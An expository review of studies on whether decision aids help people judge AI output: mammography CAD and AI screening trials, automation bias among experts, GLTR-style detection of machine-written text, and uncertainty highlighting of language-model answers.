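In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015) studied computer-aided detection (CAD) in ordinary use. They analyzed 625,625 mammograms that 271 US radiologists had read between 2003 and 2009. The radiologists had used CAD for about four-fifths of the mammograms. The researchers then used cancer registries to identify which women were diagnosed with cancer within a year.

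| | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected (sensitivity) | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 4.1 | 4.1 |

These rates correspond to a d′ of about 2.4 with the software and 2.5 without it, so there is no sign that radiologists got better at telling cancer from healthy tissue. With the software, they found more cases of ductal carcinoma in situ (1.2 per 1,000 women, against 0.9 without it), an early form of cancer that has not spread into surrounding tissue. They did not find invasive cancers at a higher rate.

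The 107 radiologists who had worked both with and without the software did worse with it, detecting 83.3% of cancers compared with 89.6% without it. Lehman and colleagues urge caution because this was a subgroup and the software was not randomly assigned. Clinics that use CAD may differ from those that don't in ways the statistical adjustments missed. A large laboratory study of digital mammograms found that the software's marks had no effect on radiologists' readings.

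The paper's estimates may explain why the marks helped so little. At best, CAD would reveal one extra cancer for every 1,000 women, and radiologists would have to examine and dismiss 2,000 to 4,000 false marks to find it. Early laboratory studies had shown that the software could mark cancers, but radiologists also had to recognize which marks to believe.

### A large trial that succeeded

Newer AI has done much better in breast screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson et al., 2026) reports the final results of MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI support. In the group without AI, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is standard in Sweden.

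Radiologists also read the mammograms of women in the AI group. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious findings. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, one radiologist read each mammogram that scored 9 or lower, and two read each one that scored 10.

Breast cancer screening with AI support detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard reading (p = 0.031), and both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women. AI-supported screening was therefore better at distinguishing women with cancer from those without it. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that the AI-supported method also found 29% more cancers during screening and cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

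The trial's main measure was interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round (or within two years of a woman's last one). There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The ratio was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the trial did not show that AI reduces these cancers. It did rule out an increase of 20% or more, which was its stated aim.

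MASAI tested a whole way of working, so it can't show whether the marks made individual radiologists better at spotting cancer. Choosing which scans got a second reader may explain much of the result. In Norwegian screening data, the version of the AI used in the trial gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers found by screening but only 45.0% of interval cancers, so the cancers that radiologists missed often lacked the AI's top score too.

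The result is still hard to reconcile with a general claim that medical aids only produce agreement. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, finds its strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy, where the AI flags something in an image and randomized trials have checked the outcome. MASAI differed from the American CAD study in three main ways at once: it had a better detector, a rule for using the detector's scores, and random assignment.

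### Experts who overturn their own correct answers

An improvement on average can hide new mistakes. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts, most with over 15 years of experience, to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in tissue images. Each expert judged 20 images alone, then judged them again at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate, an explanation based on example images and a picture of the cells the AI had detected. In each round, the experts judged half of the images under time pressure from a ten-second countdown.

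The AI made the pathologists' estimates more accurate. The average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without time pressure, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with time pressure. But pathologists also need to know whether a sample contains at least 25% tumor cells, because direct DNA sequencing is unreliable below that level. In 67 of the 560 judgments made with the AI, experts moved their estimate to the AI's side of this threshold. The change corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and overturned a correct answer in 38.

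The paper's "7% automation bias rate", which the team first published in 2024, comes from these 38 cases. Rosbach and colleagues note that earlier medical studies found rates of 6% to 11%. The 7% is a share of all judgments, including those where the AI was right or the expert was already wrong, so the risk when an expert was right and the AI was wrong must have been higher. But nobody repeated the task without AI. Estimating cells by eye is difficult, and some experts would probably have changed a right answer to a wrong one on a second attempt anyway.

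Experts overturned a correct answer 19 times with the countdown and 19 times without it, but their resulting estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points with it and 19.4 without. With so few cases, that difference is only suggestive. There is better evidence that the experts relied on the AI more when hurried. Their weight of advice, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.54 with the countdown and 0.48 without it (p = 0.017). More experienced experts adjusted their estimates less.

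The paper describes this pull as an anchoring bias, but moving halfway is not irrational in itself, because the average of two independent and about equally good estimates is usually better than either. The AI's estimate still influenced the experts when it was poor, although less strongly, and that looks more like a bias.

### Does it matter that the advice comes from an AI?

People also anchor on advice from other people, so some apparent deference to machines may be a general response to advice. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, separated the two effects in a study of 1,339 Greek teachers. Each teacher saw one student's work with a proposed mark of 5 out of 10, which the researchers attributed either to a colleague or to an AI. A checklist showed which of the five answers were correct. Some teachers saw work that deserved an 8, so the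 proposed mark was too harsh, and others saw work that deserved a 2, so it was too lenient.

When the mark was too harsh, teachers ended up further from the fair mark if they believed the harsh one came from an AI rather than a colleague. The average gap was 1.58 points with the AI label and 1.38 with the colleague label, a difference of 14%, or 22% after the researchers adjusted for the teachers' characteristics and location. When the mark was too lenient, the label made no measurable difference.

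Seeing a wrong mark influenced teachers more than whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a colleague. Even when the mark carried a colleague's name and a checklist almost gave away the answer, teachers on average fell well short of fully correcting it. The researchers attribute the effect of the AI label mostly to teachers seeing the algorithm as competent. That explanation is doubtful, because teachers answered the questions about competence after choosing a mark, and on average they rated the algorithm as less able than a human grader.

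Professionals can also rely too little on automated advice. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) gave radiologists an AI's predictions and found no improvement on average, although information about the patient's context did help. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. They also treated the AI's opinion and their own as independent, although both were partly based on the same image. Opinions that share a source tend to share mistakes, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between independent opinions.

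One person can show both tendencies. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people responded too little to an AI's predictions, largely because they were overconfident in their own information. They also put in less effort when the AI was confident. Telling such people to trust the AI less would make them respond even less to its predictions, and telling them to trust it more could further reduce their effort.

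### What 106 experiments add up to

In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 such experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. Each was published between January 2020 and June 2023 and measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments contained 370 comparisons, and the researchers expressed each difference in standard deviations so that they could average results from different tasks.

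People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations. But they did worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39), so the typical aid in these experiments did not achieve complementary performance.

The average combines gains and losses. Adding the AI produced a gain of 0.46 over people alone when the people were better than the AI, but adding people produced a loss of 0.54 compared with the AI alone when the AI was better. In one experiment on sorting images of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In another on fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%.

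Vaccaro and her colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI. That would explain both results, since the bird experts could tell which of the AI's suggestions were good, while people who could barely spot a fake review had little basis for overruling it. Teams did worse than the better partner alone on tasks that required a decision. They did slightly better on tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, but that gain was not statistically significant, and only about a tenth of the comparisons came from such tasks. Showing an explanation or the AI's confidence made no detectable difference to how teams compared with the better partner.

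The standard is somewhat harsh on the teams, because picking the better of two measured scores tends to pick the one that benefited from luck, which makes the baseline a little too high. The experiments also varied a great deal, so the average is a poor guide to any particular aid. Still, judging whether a model's output is correct is a decision task, and AI has improved greatly since the search ended in June 2023. Overseers today are more likely to be in the position of the people who sorted hotel reviews than of those who sorted birds.

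## Does coloring words by probability help people recognize machine-written text?

People without help are poor at recognizing machine-written text. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarizes earlier research in which they were 50–52% accurate across six experiments with 4,600 participants, where guessing would give 50%. The best-known visual aid for this task is GLTR (Giant Language model Test Room), which researchers at Harvard and IBM released in 2019. It colors each word of a text by how predictable the word was.

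### How the colors work

*GLTR* (Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush, 2019) assumes that systems that generate text favor likely words. A system that picked freely among all the words a language model could write next would occasionally pick an absurd one, so most systems choose only from the most likely words or raise their probability. People don't follow such a rule, so a text with very few surprising words may come from a machine.

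To look for this pattern, GLTR runs the finished text through a *detection model*, which need not be the model that wrote it. The public version used a small GPT-2 model and BERT, a model that predicts a hidden word from the words on both sides. At each position the detection model supplies three numbers:

- The *probability* of the word that actually appears.
- The *rank* of that word among all the words the model could have predicted, where 1 is the likeliest.
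- The *entropy* of the prediction, −Σ *p* log *p* summed over all possible words, which measures how uncertain the model was before the word appeared. If one word has a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, the entropy is about 0.47 bits. If four words have 0.25 each, it is 2 bits.

The main display uses the rank. Words in the top 10 are green, the rest of the top 100 yellow, the rest of the top 1,000 red, and everything else purple. Here is the sentence "The cat slept on the warm accordion", with invented ranks:

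| Word | Rank | Color |
|---|---|---|
| cat | 140 | Red |
| slept | 60 | Yellow |
| on | 2 | Green |
| the | 1 | Green |
| warm | 35 | Yellow |
| accordion | 4,800 | Purple |

In "The cat sat on the floor", there are no earlier words from which to predict "The", while everything after "cat" would probably be green. A sentence this short isn't enough to judge, and users are meant to look at the mix of colors across a whole passage. Three charts above the text summarize the ranks, probabilities and entropy, and pointing at a word shows the model's five most likely predictions for that position.

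Entropy helps readers interpret the purple words. "Accordion" is a mild surprise after "the warm", where dozens of nouns would fit. A purple word is a stronger hint of a human author when the model gave another word a very high probability, and Gehrmann and colleagues found more such words in *New York Times* articles than in GPT-2's text. GLTR's colors are meant for judging who wrote a text, while other highlights use similar numbers to mark likely errors.

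### The user study

The participants were 35 volunteers from a university class on language processing. Each judged five texts without the colors and then five with them, deciding within 90 seconds which were real. Two of the five texts in each round came from GPT-2, one from Heliograf (the *Washington Post*'s automatic system for local sports and election reports) and two from the *New York Times*. Between the rounds, the researchers gave a short tutorial on the colors, with one human-written and one generated example. They randomized which texts appeared in which round.

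With the display, the students' accuracy rose from 54.2% to 72.3% (p < 0.001). Only 42.1% of them said it had made them more accurate, and 37.1% said it had helped them spot machine-written text faster.

Because 60% of the texts were fake, a student who called everything fake would have scored 60%, well above the first-round result. The students had accepted 56.0% of the texts as real when only 40% were, so the colors or the tutorial may simply have made them more suspicious.

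The published figures show that the students got better at telling real texts from fakes. Their first-round accuracy of 54.2% and trust rate of 56.0% imply that they accepted about 63% of the real texts and 51% of the fakes. (The paper gives 51.4% as the rate for GPT-2's texts alone, but the totals only add up if it covers all the fakes.) That corresponds to a discrimination score (d′) of about 0.3, too small to distinguish from zero with 175 judgments. At that level of discrimination, changing how readily they accepted texts could have raised their accuracy to only about 61%. Reaching 72.3% requires a d′ of at least 1.1, on the usual assumption of two equal bell curves.

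It is less clear that the colors caused the improvement. Everyone saw the plain texts first and had a tutorial between the rounds, so practice or the tutorial could have helped. The paper's abstract says the improvement came "without any prior training", which is hard to reconcile with the tutorial. The statistical adjustments for native speakers and for how hard each student found the task do not separate these effects, but a third round without colors, or a second group that had the tutorial but no colors, would have done so.

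Comparing the students with a classifier that uses only the colors can show whether the students added anything to them. Gehrmann and colleagues trained a simple classifier on only the share of words in each color and tested it on sources left out of its training. Its AUC was 0.87 ± 0.07. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen machine text gets a more machine-like score than a randomly chosen human one, so 0.5 is guessing. Under the same bell-curve assumption, 0.87 corresponds to about 79% accuracy on the students' mix of texts, with a range of about 74% to 87%.

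The students' 72.3% is just below that range. The comparison is rough, because the classifier was trained on labeled examples and tested on different texts from the students', including children's books and scientific abstracts. Still, it provides no evidence that people looking at the colors did better than a classifier that counted them.

*GLTR* does show that the display can teach people something. Some students noticed that a generated story kept repeating the name Pérez instead of switching to "he", and that Heliograf reused sentence structures. But a reader can see these patterns in plain black text once someone has pointed them out.

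### Do models still choose likely words?

The fakes in the study came from an early model that kept closely to its most likely words. *Machine Generated Text* (2022), a survey of detection methods, notes that GLTR's designers had GPT-2 in mind, and that untrained people found GPT-2's text significantly easier to recognize than text from its successor, GPT-3. An earlier survey, *Automatic Detection of Machine Generated Text* (2020), says that GLTR makes it easy to flag machine-written text but hard to be confident that a text isn't machine-written. A few purple words are weak evidence of a human author if a system can be set to choose unusual words more often.

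The most recent test is by Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood*. They scored human and AI texts from three English collections with a language model called Falcon-7B and calculated the AUC of several detection methods, here in percent:

| Score | GEN | DetectRL-X | HART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average likelihood of the words | 43.0 | 55.5 | 75.8 |
| Likelihood combined with rank | 47.9 | 53.3 | 81.3 |
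| The team's new method | 94.2 | 91.9 | 98.3 |

The measures in the first two rows are the closest to what GLTR displays. They help somewhat to distinguish AI text from human text on HART and barely help on DetectRL-X. On GEN they score below 50%, meaning the AI texts tended to contain the *less* likely words. With a threshold that wrongly flagged at most 5% of human texts, average likelihood caught only about 9% of the AI texts in the first two collections and 15% in the third.

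Models also differ greatly in how predictable their text is. For text from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the AUC of average likelihood was 2.8%, so a reader who took predictable words as a sign of machine writing would have picked the wrong text from nearly every pair of human and machine texts. For the larger GPT-OSS-120B, the AUC was 78.3%. A user who doesn't know which model might have written a text can't know whether the colors for predictable words suggest a machine or a person.

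The new method also uses word probabilities, so they still contain a good deal of evidence about authorship. It computes how much more predictable each word becomes when the scoring model has all the preceding text instead of just the previous word. It then subtracts the increase expected under the model and adds up the differences over the whole document. Nobody could do this by eye, and a display that showed the total would give readers a verdict instead of helping them judge the text themselves.

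Another study gives some support to GLTR's basic idea. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Salience of Low-Probability Tokens for AI-Generated Text Detection*, compared human news articles with continuations by LLaMA3-8B. Among the least likely 15% of words in each text, the AI's words were 9.7 times as probable as the human ones, while among high-probability words the ratio was only 1.4. So if colors help at all, readers should look at how surprising the rare words are and ignore the green ones, which are mostly stock phrases that everyone uses. But the result may not apply to current chatbots, because a 2024 model continuing an article from its first 30 tokens is much closer to GPT-2's situation than a chatbot is.

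Other tests point to limits that changing the colors would not remove. In *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026), the task was to decide which of two dialogues involved an AI. DetectGPT, which measures how much a text's probability falls when its wording changes slightly, was right 46% of the time, although it ran on a very small scoring model. The commercial detector GPTZero was right 86% to 89% of the time. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) warns that detectors do much worse on short answers and on essays that a person and an AI wrote together.

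Using several detectors doesn't help much with text written partly by a person and partly by AI. *C-HAT-Bench* (2026), a test on Chinese text, found that ten detectors that need no special training responded similarly to different kinds of human-AI collaboration, probably because they all rely on word probabilities, ranks and related statistics.

### Whom the colors accuse

A method that treats predictable writing as a sign of a machine will wrongly flag predictable human writing, such as text that relies on common words and set phrases. Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *NOTAI.AI*, name students and non-native writers as the groups most at risk from uneven performance. Such a method can also flag famous texts, because a model may have memorized them. In 2023, news outlets reported that detectors were flagging the US Constitution as AI-generated.

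Even a fairly low error rate produces many false accusations when most writers are honest. The detector in *NOTAI.AI*, which combines probabilities with other evidence, caught about 96% of AI texts in the paper's own test and wrongly flagged 71 of 1,340 human ones (5.3%). If those rates held in a school where AI wrote 100 of 1,000 essays, the detector would flag about 96 AI essays and 48 human ones, so one in three accusations would be false.

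People also change how they write in response to AI detection. Creo and Ranganath (2026), in *Show, Don't TELL*, describe students who add typos or "dumb down" their prose because they fear being accused of using AI. They also describe students who run their own work through "humanizers", tools that rewrite text to look less AI-generated. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* recommends looking at evidence from outside the text, such as keystroke logs or a video of the writing session.

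### Experience and feedback

Some people can recognize machine-written text without colored words. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, paid freelancers to judge whether nonfiction articles were machine-written. The freelancers judged 300 articles in five batches of 60. Half of each batch came from American newspapers and magazines, and AI models had written the other half from the same headlines.

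In the first batch, four people who rarely or never used language models for writing labeled 57% of the AI articles and about 52% of the human articles as AI-generated, a d′ of about 0.1. Their average confidence was 4.03 out of 5. Five people who often used these models for writing or editing caught 93% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about 3% of the human ones, a d′ above 3. They had no training and never learned which answers were wrong. Over all 300 articles, the majority vote of these five was wrong on one.

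The later batches were harder because Russell and colleagues paraphrased some of the AI texts and, in the last batch, told a newer model, o1-pro, to write in a more human way. The experts' majority vote still identified every AI article in that batch, while the probability-based detectors Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars caught 23% and 7%. Pangram, a commercial detector, did about as well as the people. Individual experts were less reliable than their majority vote. One caught only 17% of o1-pro's ordinary articles and none of the humanized ones because they relied too heavily on signs of informality. Another wrongly flagged 23% of the human articles in the last batch.

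The inexperienced readers took any fancy or rare word as a sign of AI, whereas GLTR treats rare words as a sign of human writing. The experienced readers knew which words models overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial", and also looked for formulaic structure and vaguely optimistic endings. An old detection model may well rank a word like "testament" low and color it red or purple, as if a person had chosen it.

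Nine people is a small sample, though, and the study can't show that using ChatGPT causes the skill. The researchers found one excellent reader first, then recruited four more with similar backgrounds, who may have been careful readers before they used a chatbot. The models in the study also date from 2024.

Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) provide better causal evidence in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* because they randomly assigned participants. They showed 254 native Czech speakers 17 pairs of short passages, one from a person and one from GPT-4o, and asked which was human. Half of the participants learned after every pair whether they had been right, and they averaged 65.1% correct (95% interval 62.4 to 67.8). The other half got no feedback until the end and averaged 55.4% (52.0 to 58.7).

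Since each pair contained exactly one AI text, participants could not have raised their scores by becoming more suspicious of every text. The group with feedback also improved with practice, with the odds of a right answer rising about 5% per pair, while the other group did not. The feedback seems to have worked mainly by correcting false beliefs. Participants tended to assume that the more readable text was the human one. Those without feedback relied on this assumption more, and when they were most certain, they were right less than half the time.

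Sixty-five percent is still well below the accuracy of Russell's experts. The passages were only about 100 words long, and the participants had minutes of practice, compared with months or years for the experts. The two studies also differ on whether experience with AI helps. In the Czech experiment, how often people used AI did not predict their accuracy in either group. Perhaps the skill comes only from uses that require attention to a chatbot's writing habits, such as editing its prose every day, and not from uses like asking it for recipes.

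If a few minutes of feedback can add 10 points, a tutorial with a labeled example could account for part of the 18-point gain with GLTR in 2019. But according to *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, earlier attempts to train people on GPT-3's text raised accuracy only to about 55%.

### Detectors that explain themselves

More recent tools try to combine a strong detector with reasons a person can check. *Show, Don't TELL* presents a system called TELL that marks passages and comments on each. In one example, it marks a sentence about a network with "two servers", one of which is actually the client, and explains that the contradiction suggests an AI wrote the text. A reader can check that reasoning against the sentence, which isn't possible with only a score such as "95% AI".

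Creo and Ranganath report an AUC of 0.927, with 64% of AI texts caught when 1% of human texts are wrongly flagged. To measure the quality of the comments, they had five language models compare them with comments by Russell's human experts, and TELL's won 72.3% of the time. They had no budget for a test with people, so the 72.3% measures only how convincing the comments are to language models. TELL's comments were also longer on average than the human ones, and the team had built TELL from one of the five judges. They warn that explanations can anchor users to a wrong verdict.

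*NOTAI.AI*, by Marchenko Breneur and colleagues, lists the features that pushed the detector toward "AI" or "human" and can turn them into a short written explanation. Two language models rated 94.5% and 98.6% of these explanations as faithful to the detector's evidence. The researchers didn't test their tool on users either, and they say their evaluation doesn't show that it improves anyone's judgment.

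But a reader may have no way to assess an explanation even when it is faithful. In the notes supplied to the explaining model, an average sentence length below 20 tokens supports "AI", 20 to 27 supports "human", and 29 to 36 supports "AI" again. A teacher who reads that an essay's sentence length counts against the student can confirm the number but won't know why it should matter.

In *Towards an Understanding and Explanation for Mixed-Initiative Artificial Scientific Text Detection*, Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2023) built a set of linked charts that showed how a scientific abstract compared with human-written and machine-written ones. In a user study, 12 researchers were 7% more accurate with the charts than without them, and 10 of the 12 improved. Their confidence rose by 13%.

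That result has weaknesses similar to GLTR's. Machines had written 45 of the 60 texts in each condition, so calling every text fake would have scored 75%, and the 12 participants had earlier helped design the system. They also tended to look for features that supported their first guess, even when the charts showed that those features had hardly affected the model's decision. Users who do this become more confident in an opinion they haven't used the aid to test, which is a different failure from following the machine blindly.

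### One reader, with and without colors

In *Does AI-Generated Scientific Text Follow Human Argumentation Patterns?*, Sadallah, Sheikh Asadi and van der Plas (October 2026) varied whether a reader saw colored labels and kept the reader's preparation the same. The colors marked steps in an argument, such as reviewing earlier research or pointing out a gap in it, not word probability. One student from outside the project read 120 introductions to linguistics articles, 60 by the original authors and 60 by Claude Opus 4.8, and saw the colors on half of them.

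The student correctly identified 54 of the 60 introductions shown with colors and 54 of the 60 shown without. Across both sets, the student mistook six AI introductions for human writing and six human ones for AI writing, so the 90% accuracy doesn't come from favoring either answer.

Beforehand, the student read a guide to the argument steps and a summary of how the models' introductions differ from human ones. Human authors often skip a step or return to an earlier one, while the models tend to include every step in the standard order. The student reported working out the steps mentally when there were no colors, and named structure as a reason for 58 of the 60 uncolored judgments. When the researchers gave Claude the same guide, its introductions became more rigid. The student caught all 30 of these, compared with 24 of the 30 Claude wrote from a plain request.

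Sadallah and colleagues conclude that a reader who knows what to look for doesn't need the labels. That is the most natural interpretation, but results from a single reader can't establish it. If the judgments are treated as independent, the margin of error on the difference between the two conditions is about 11 points either way, so the study could have missed a modest benefit or harm. No one read the introductions without the summary, so it is unclear how much the summary contributed to the 90%.

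### Pictures and video

Researchers studying fake videos have tried showing people a plain verdict and showing them the evidence. Groh, Epstein and colleagues (2022), in *Deepfake detection by human crowds, machines, and machine-informed crowds*, ran two online studies with 15,016 participants. Ordinary viewers and a leading detector were about equally accurate but made different mistakes. People who saw the detector's prediction were more accurate than either people or the detector alone, but wrong predictions often made them less accurate.

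For *Deepfake Caricatures*, Fosco, Josephs and colleagues (2022) trained a model on human responses to find the places where a fake face looks wrong, then exaggerated those distortions until the face visibly warped. Viewers detected many more fakes this way, even when they saw the videos only briefly. Unlike GLTR's colors, a warped face can be understood without a tutorial. But if the model finds nothing to exaggerate in a good fake, the video will look normal.

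## Does displaying a model's uncertainty help people find its errors?

Some tools use GLTR-style word coloring to mark the parts of a model's answer that may be wrong. The marks could help an overseer decide what to check, provided they are informative and the overseer has a practical way of checking.

### Where an uncertainty score comes from

Villavicencio and colleagues describe three sources of uncertainty scores:

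- *Token probabilities.* The model computes these anyway as it writes, so they cost almost nothing, but developers don't always release them.
- *The model's own stated confidence.* A developer asks the model for a number, such as "80%". This works with any chatbot, but models tend to overstate their confidence.
- *Agreement among repeated answers.* A developer asks the same question several times and measures how far the answers agree. This takes several runs, and a model that repeats the same misconception every time will look certain. Jain and colleagues used this method for the confidence scores that they showed to fact-checking raters.

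Some methods ask a model to judge its answer and use the probability of its reply to measure confidence. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked a model whether its short trivia answers were true or false, and used the probability it gave to "true" as its confidence.

To shade single words, Villavicencio and colleagues start from the logarithm of each token's probability. They average these logarithms over the tokens that make up a word, and then calculate

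uncertainty = 1 − exp(average log probability)

Suppose a model splits "uncertainty" into "un", "certain" and "ty", with probabilities of 0.40, 0.90 and 0.95 (invented figures). The logarithms are −0.92, −0.11 and −0.05, which average −0.36. Since exp(−0.36) is 0.70, the word gets an uncertainty score of 1 − 0.70, or 30%. Averaging keeps long words from looking uncertain just because they have many parts, but it can also hide uncertainty. The probability of the whole word is 0.40 × 0.90 × 0.95, or 0.34, which would give a score of 66%.

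### Improbable is not the same as wrong

A word can be improbable simply because there were several good ways to continue, as with "1911" in the Curie sentence. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives examples from programs written by Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI. Many names would work for a new variable, so each has a fairly low probability. The model is also often uncertain whether to start a new loop or return a result, even when either could lead to a working program. Highlighting improbable tokens therefore marked correct words such as "class", "if" and "return".

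The same highlights missed obvious mistakes. In one program, Codex used "end" as a keyword, which Python does not have, and named a function "is_ugly" when the instructions called for "isUgly". Neither error was improbable enough to trigger a highlight.

In prose, a model's earlier mistakes also affect its later probabilities. After falsely writing that a drug is officially approved for treating acne, the model may assign a high probability to a sentence about how that approval "reflects its established role." The justification for a false claim can therefore look more certain than it should.

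Scores for whole answers avoid some of these problems, but they still don't separate right answers from wrong ones very well, and good calibration doesn't guarantee that they will. For example, a model that is right 75% of the time and reports 75% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its score doesn't help anyone find the errors. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews published results on realistic factual questions and finds that the AUC for separating right answers from wrong ones is mostly between 0.70 and 0.85 (a d′ of about 0.7 to 1.5). In the paper's illustration, a model with a well-calibrated score is wrong 25% of the time, and cutting that to 5% by withholding doubtful answers would also withhold more than half of the correct ones.

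A display based on such a score would highlight many correct answers. Suppose the AUC is 0.78, the scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, and 10 of 100 answers are wrong. A threshold that highlights 20% of the right answers would highlight about 60% of the wrong ones, so the overseer would see 24 highlighted answers, of which 6 are wrong. Checking 24 answers at random would find only two or three errors. But 18 of the 24 highlights would be false alarms, and four errors would not be highlighted.

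### Answers, steps or words

In the medical experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, 192 people without medical jobs answered eight yes-or-no questions, such as whether spironolactone is approved in the United States for treating acne. Each question came with an answer that GPT-4o mini had written in advance, and half the answers were wrong. Participants could follow the links in the answer or search the web before deciding.

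The researchers randomly assigned 48 people to each of four groups. One group saw no uncertainty information, and another saw a bar with a single score for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram that broke the answer into a main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with a score. The fourth saw uncertain words shaded red and could set the threshold for shading.

People who saw shaded words agreed with the model 73.0% of the time, compared with 67.4% for people who saw no uncertainty. The other two displays did not significantly change agreement. The published rates for right and wrong answers are enough to work out discrimination and criterion:

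| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | *c* | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 82.7% | 51.7% | 0.90 | −0.49 | 65.7% |
| Whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 0.60 | −0.43 | 61.7% |
| Each step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 0.87 | −0.48 | 64.6% |
| Each word | 88.6% | 57.3% | 1.02 | −0.69 | 64.8% |

The shading raised acceptance by about 6 points for both right and wrong answers. The change in d′ from 0.90 to 1.02 is well within the margin of error, which is about ±0.4 if every judgment is independent. The criterion moved by 0.20, which is about equal to its margin of error. So the shading probably made people more willing to agree, but there is no good evidence that it helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. Even the evidence for more agreement is fairly weak, because the increase only just reached statistical significance and the researchers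 compared more than ten measures.

Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that when a display shades only a few words, the rest of the answer may look safe. Some participants said the shading guided their attention, while others called it "visual noise".

The diagram of steps instead reduced checking. People who saw it clicked on links in 31.8% of cases, compared with 55.7% for people who saw no uncertainty, and searched the web in 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. They seem to have treated the diagram itself as a check. They did search more often when the model was wrong (33.9%) than when it was right (15.7%), while people without an uncertainty display showed no significant difference. But this better targeting did not lead to better answers, perhaps because they checked less overall.

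The experiment can't show that the amount of detail caused these differences. The word scores came from token probabilities, while the scores for steps and whole answers came from the model's stated confidence. The displays also looked very different, and the diagram rearranged the argument as well as adding numbers to it. Villavicencio and colleagues argue that each level of detail calls for its own method in practice. Their design is reasonable for comparing realistic displays, but the diagram might have discouraged link-checking even without any scores.

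They suggest that accuracy did not improve because the questions were difficult and models are overconfident. Overconfidence is a poor explanation for the whole-answer display. Its uncertainty scores for the four wrong answers were 87%, 75%, 55% and 42%, while three of the right answers had 52%, 21% and 7%. Someone who rejected every answer with a score above 50% would have judged five of these seven correctly. Seven answers are far too few to assess a scoring method, but the scores were useful for these questions, and people who saw them still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. Several participants complained that they could not tell how the system had arrived at its scores.

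### Overall confidence scores before chatbots

Research on older AI systems gives some reason to expect more from a single score. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports that Bansal and colleagues found that a numerical confidence score helped people do better at classifying the sentiment of texts and answering questions. In an experiment on house prices, Prabhudesai and colleagues found that a chart of the model's uncertainty made people slow down and think more analytically.

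In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020), Zhang, Liao and Bellamy tested showing people a single confidence score for each prediction. The scores helped people match their trust to how likely the model was to be right, but did not by themselves make people's decisions more accurate. The researchers suggested that people also need knowledge that the model lacks. Someone who learns that a prediction is doubtful can improve on it only if they have a better answer or a way to find one.

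### Highlights that led people to the error

Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, gave people an easy way to find a better answer. Participants chose between pairs of SUVs for a delivery business, and the right choice was the car with more cargo space for its length. In a first experiment, 90 people used either an ordinary search engine or a tool built on GPT-3.5. The tool's users took about half as long. On the last pair, however, the tool tended to mix up a car's cargo volumes for seats up and seats down, and only 47% of its users chose correctly, compared with 93% of search engine users.

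The second experiment tested highlights on 120 people who used a language model. One group saw plain text. A second saw numbers in red if the model had given them a probability of 50% or less. A third saw red for low probabilities and green for high ones. On the last of three tasks, where the model's first reply often contained mistakes, 26% of people with plain text chose correctly, compared with 53% with red highlights alone and 58% with both colors. On the first two tasks, where the model was mostly right, accuracy was high in all three groups.

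Since there were only two cars to choose from, guessing would have given 50%. People's follow-up questions are better evidence that the highlights led them to check. Nineteen people with plain text asked the tool outright to compare the cars on the second and third tasks. All of them got the second right and the third wrong, and only two asked a meaningful follow-up question on either. Among people with highlights who began the same way, 5 of 24 followed up on the second task and 15 of 31 on the third. They questioned the model's answer more often when it was wrong, which is better than becoming more suspicious of every answer.

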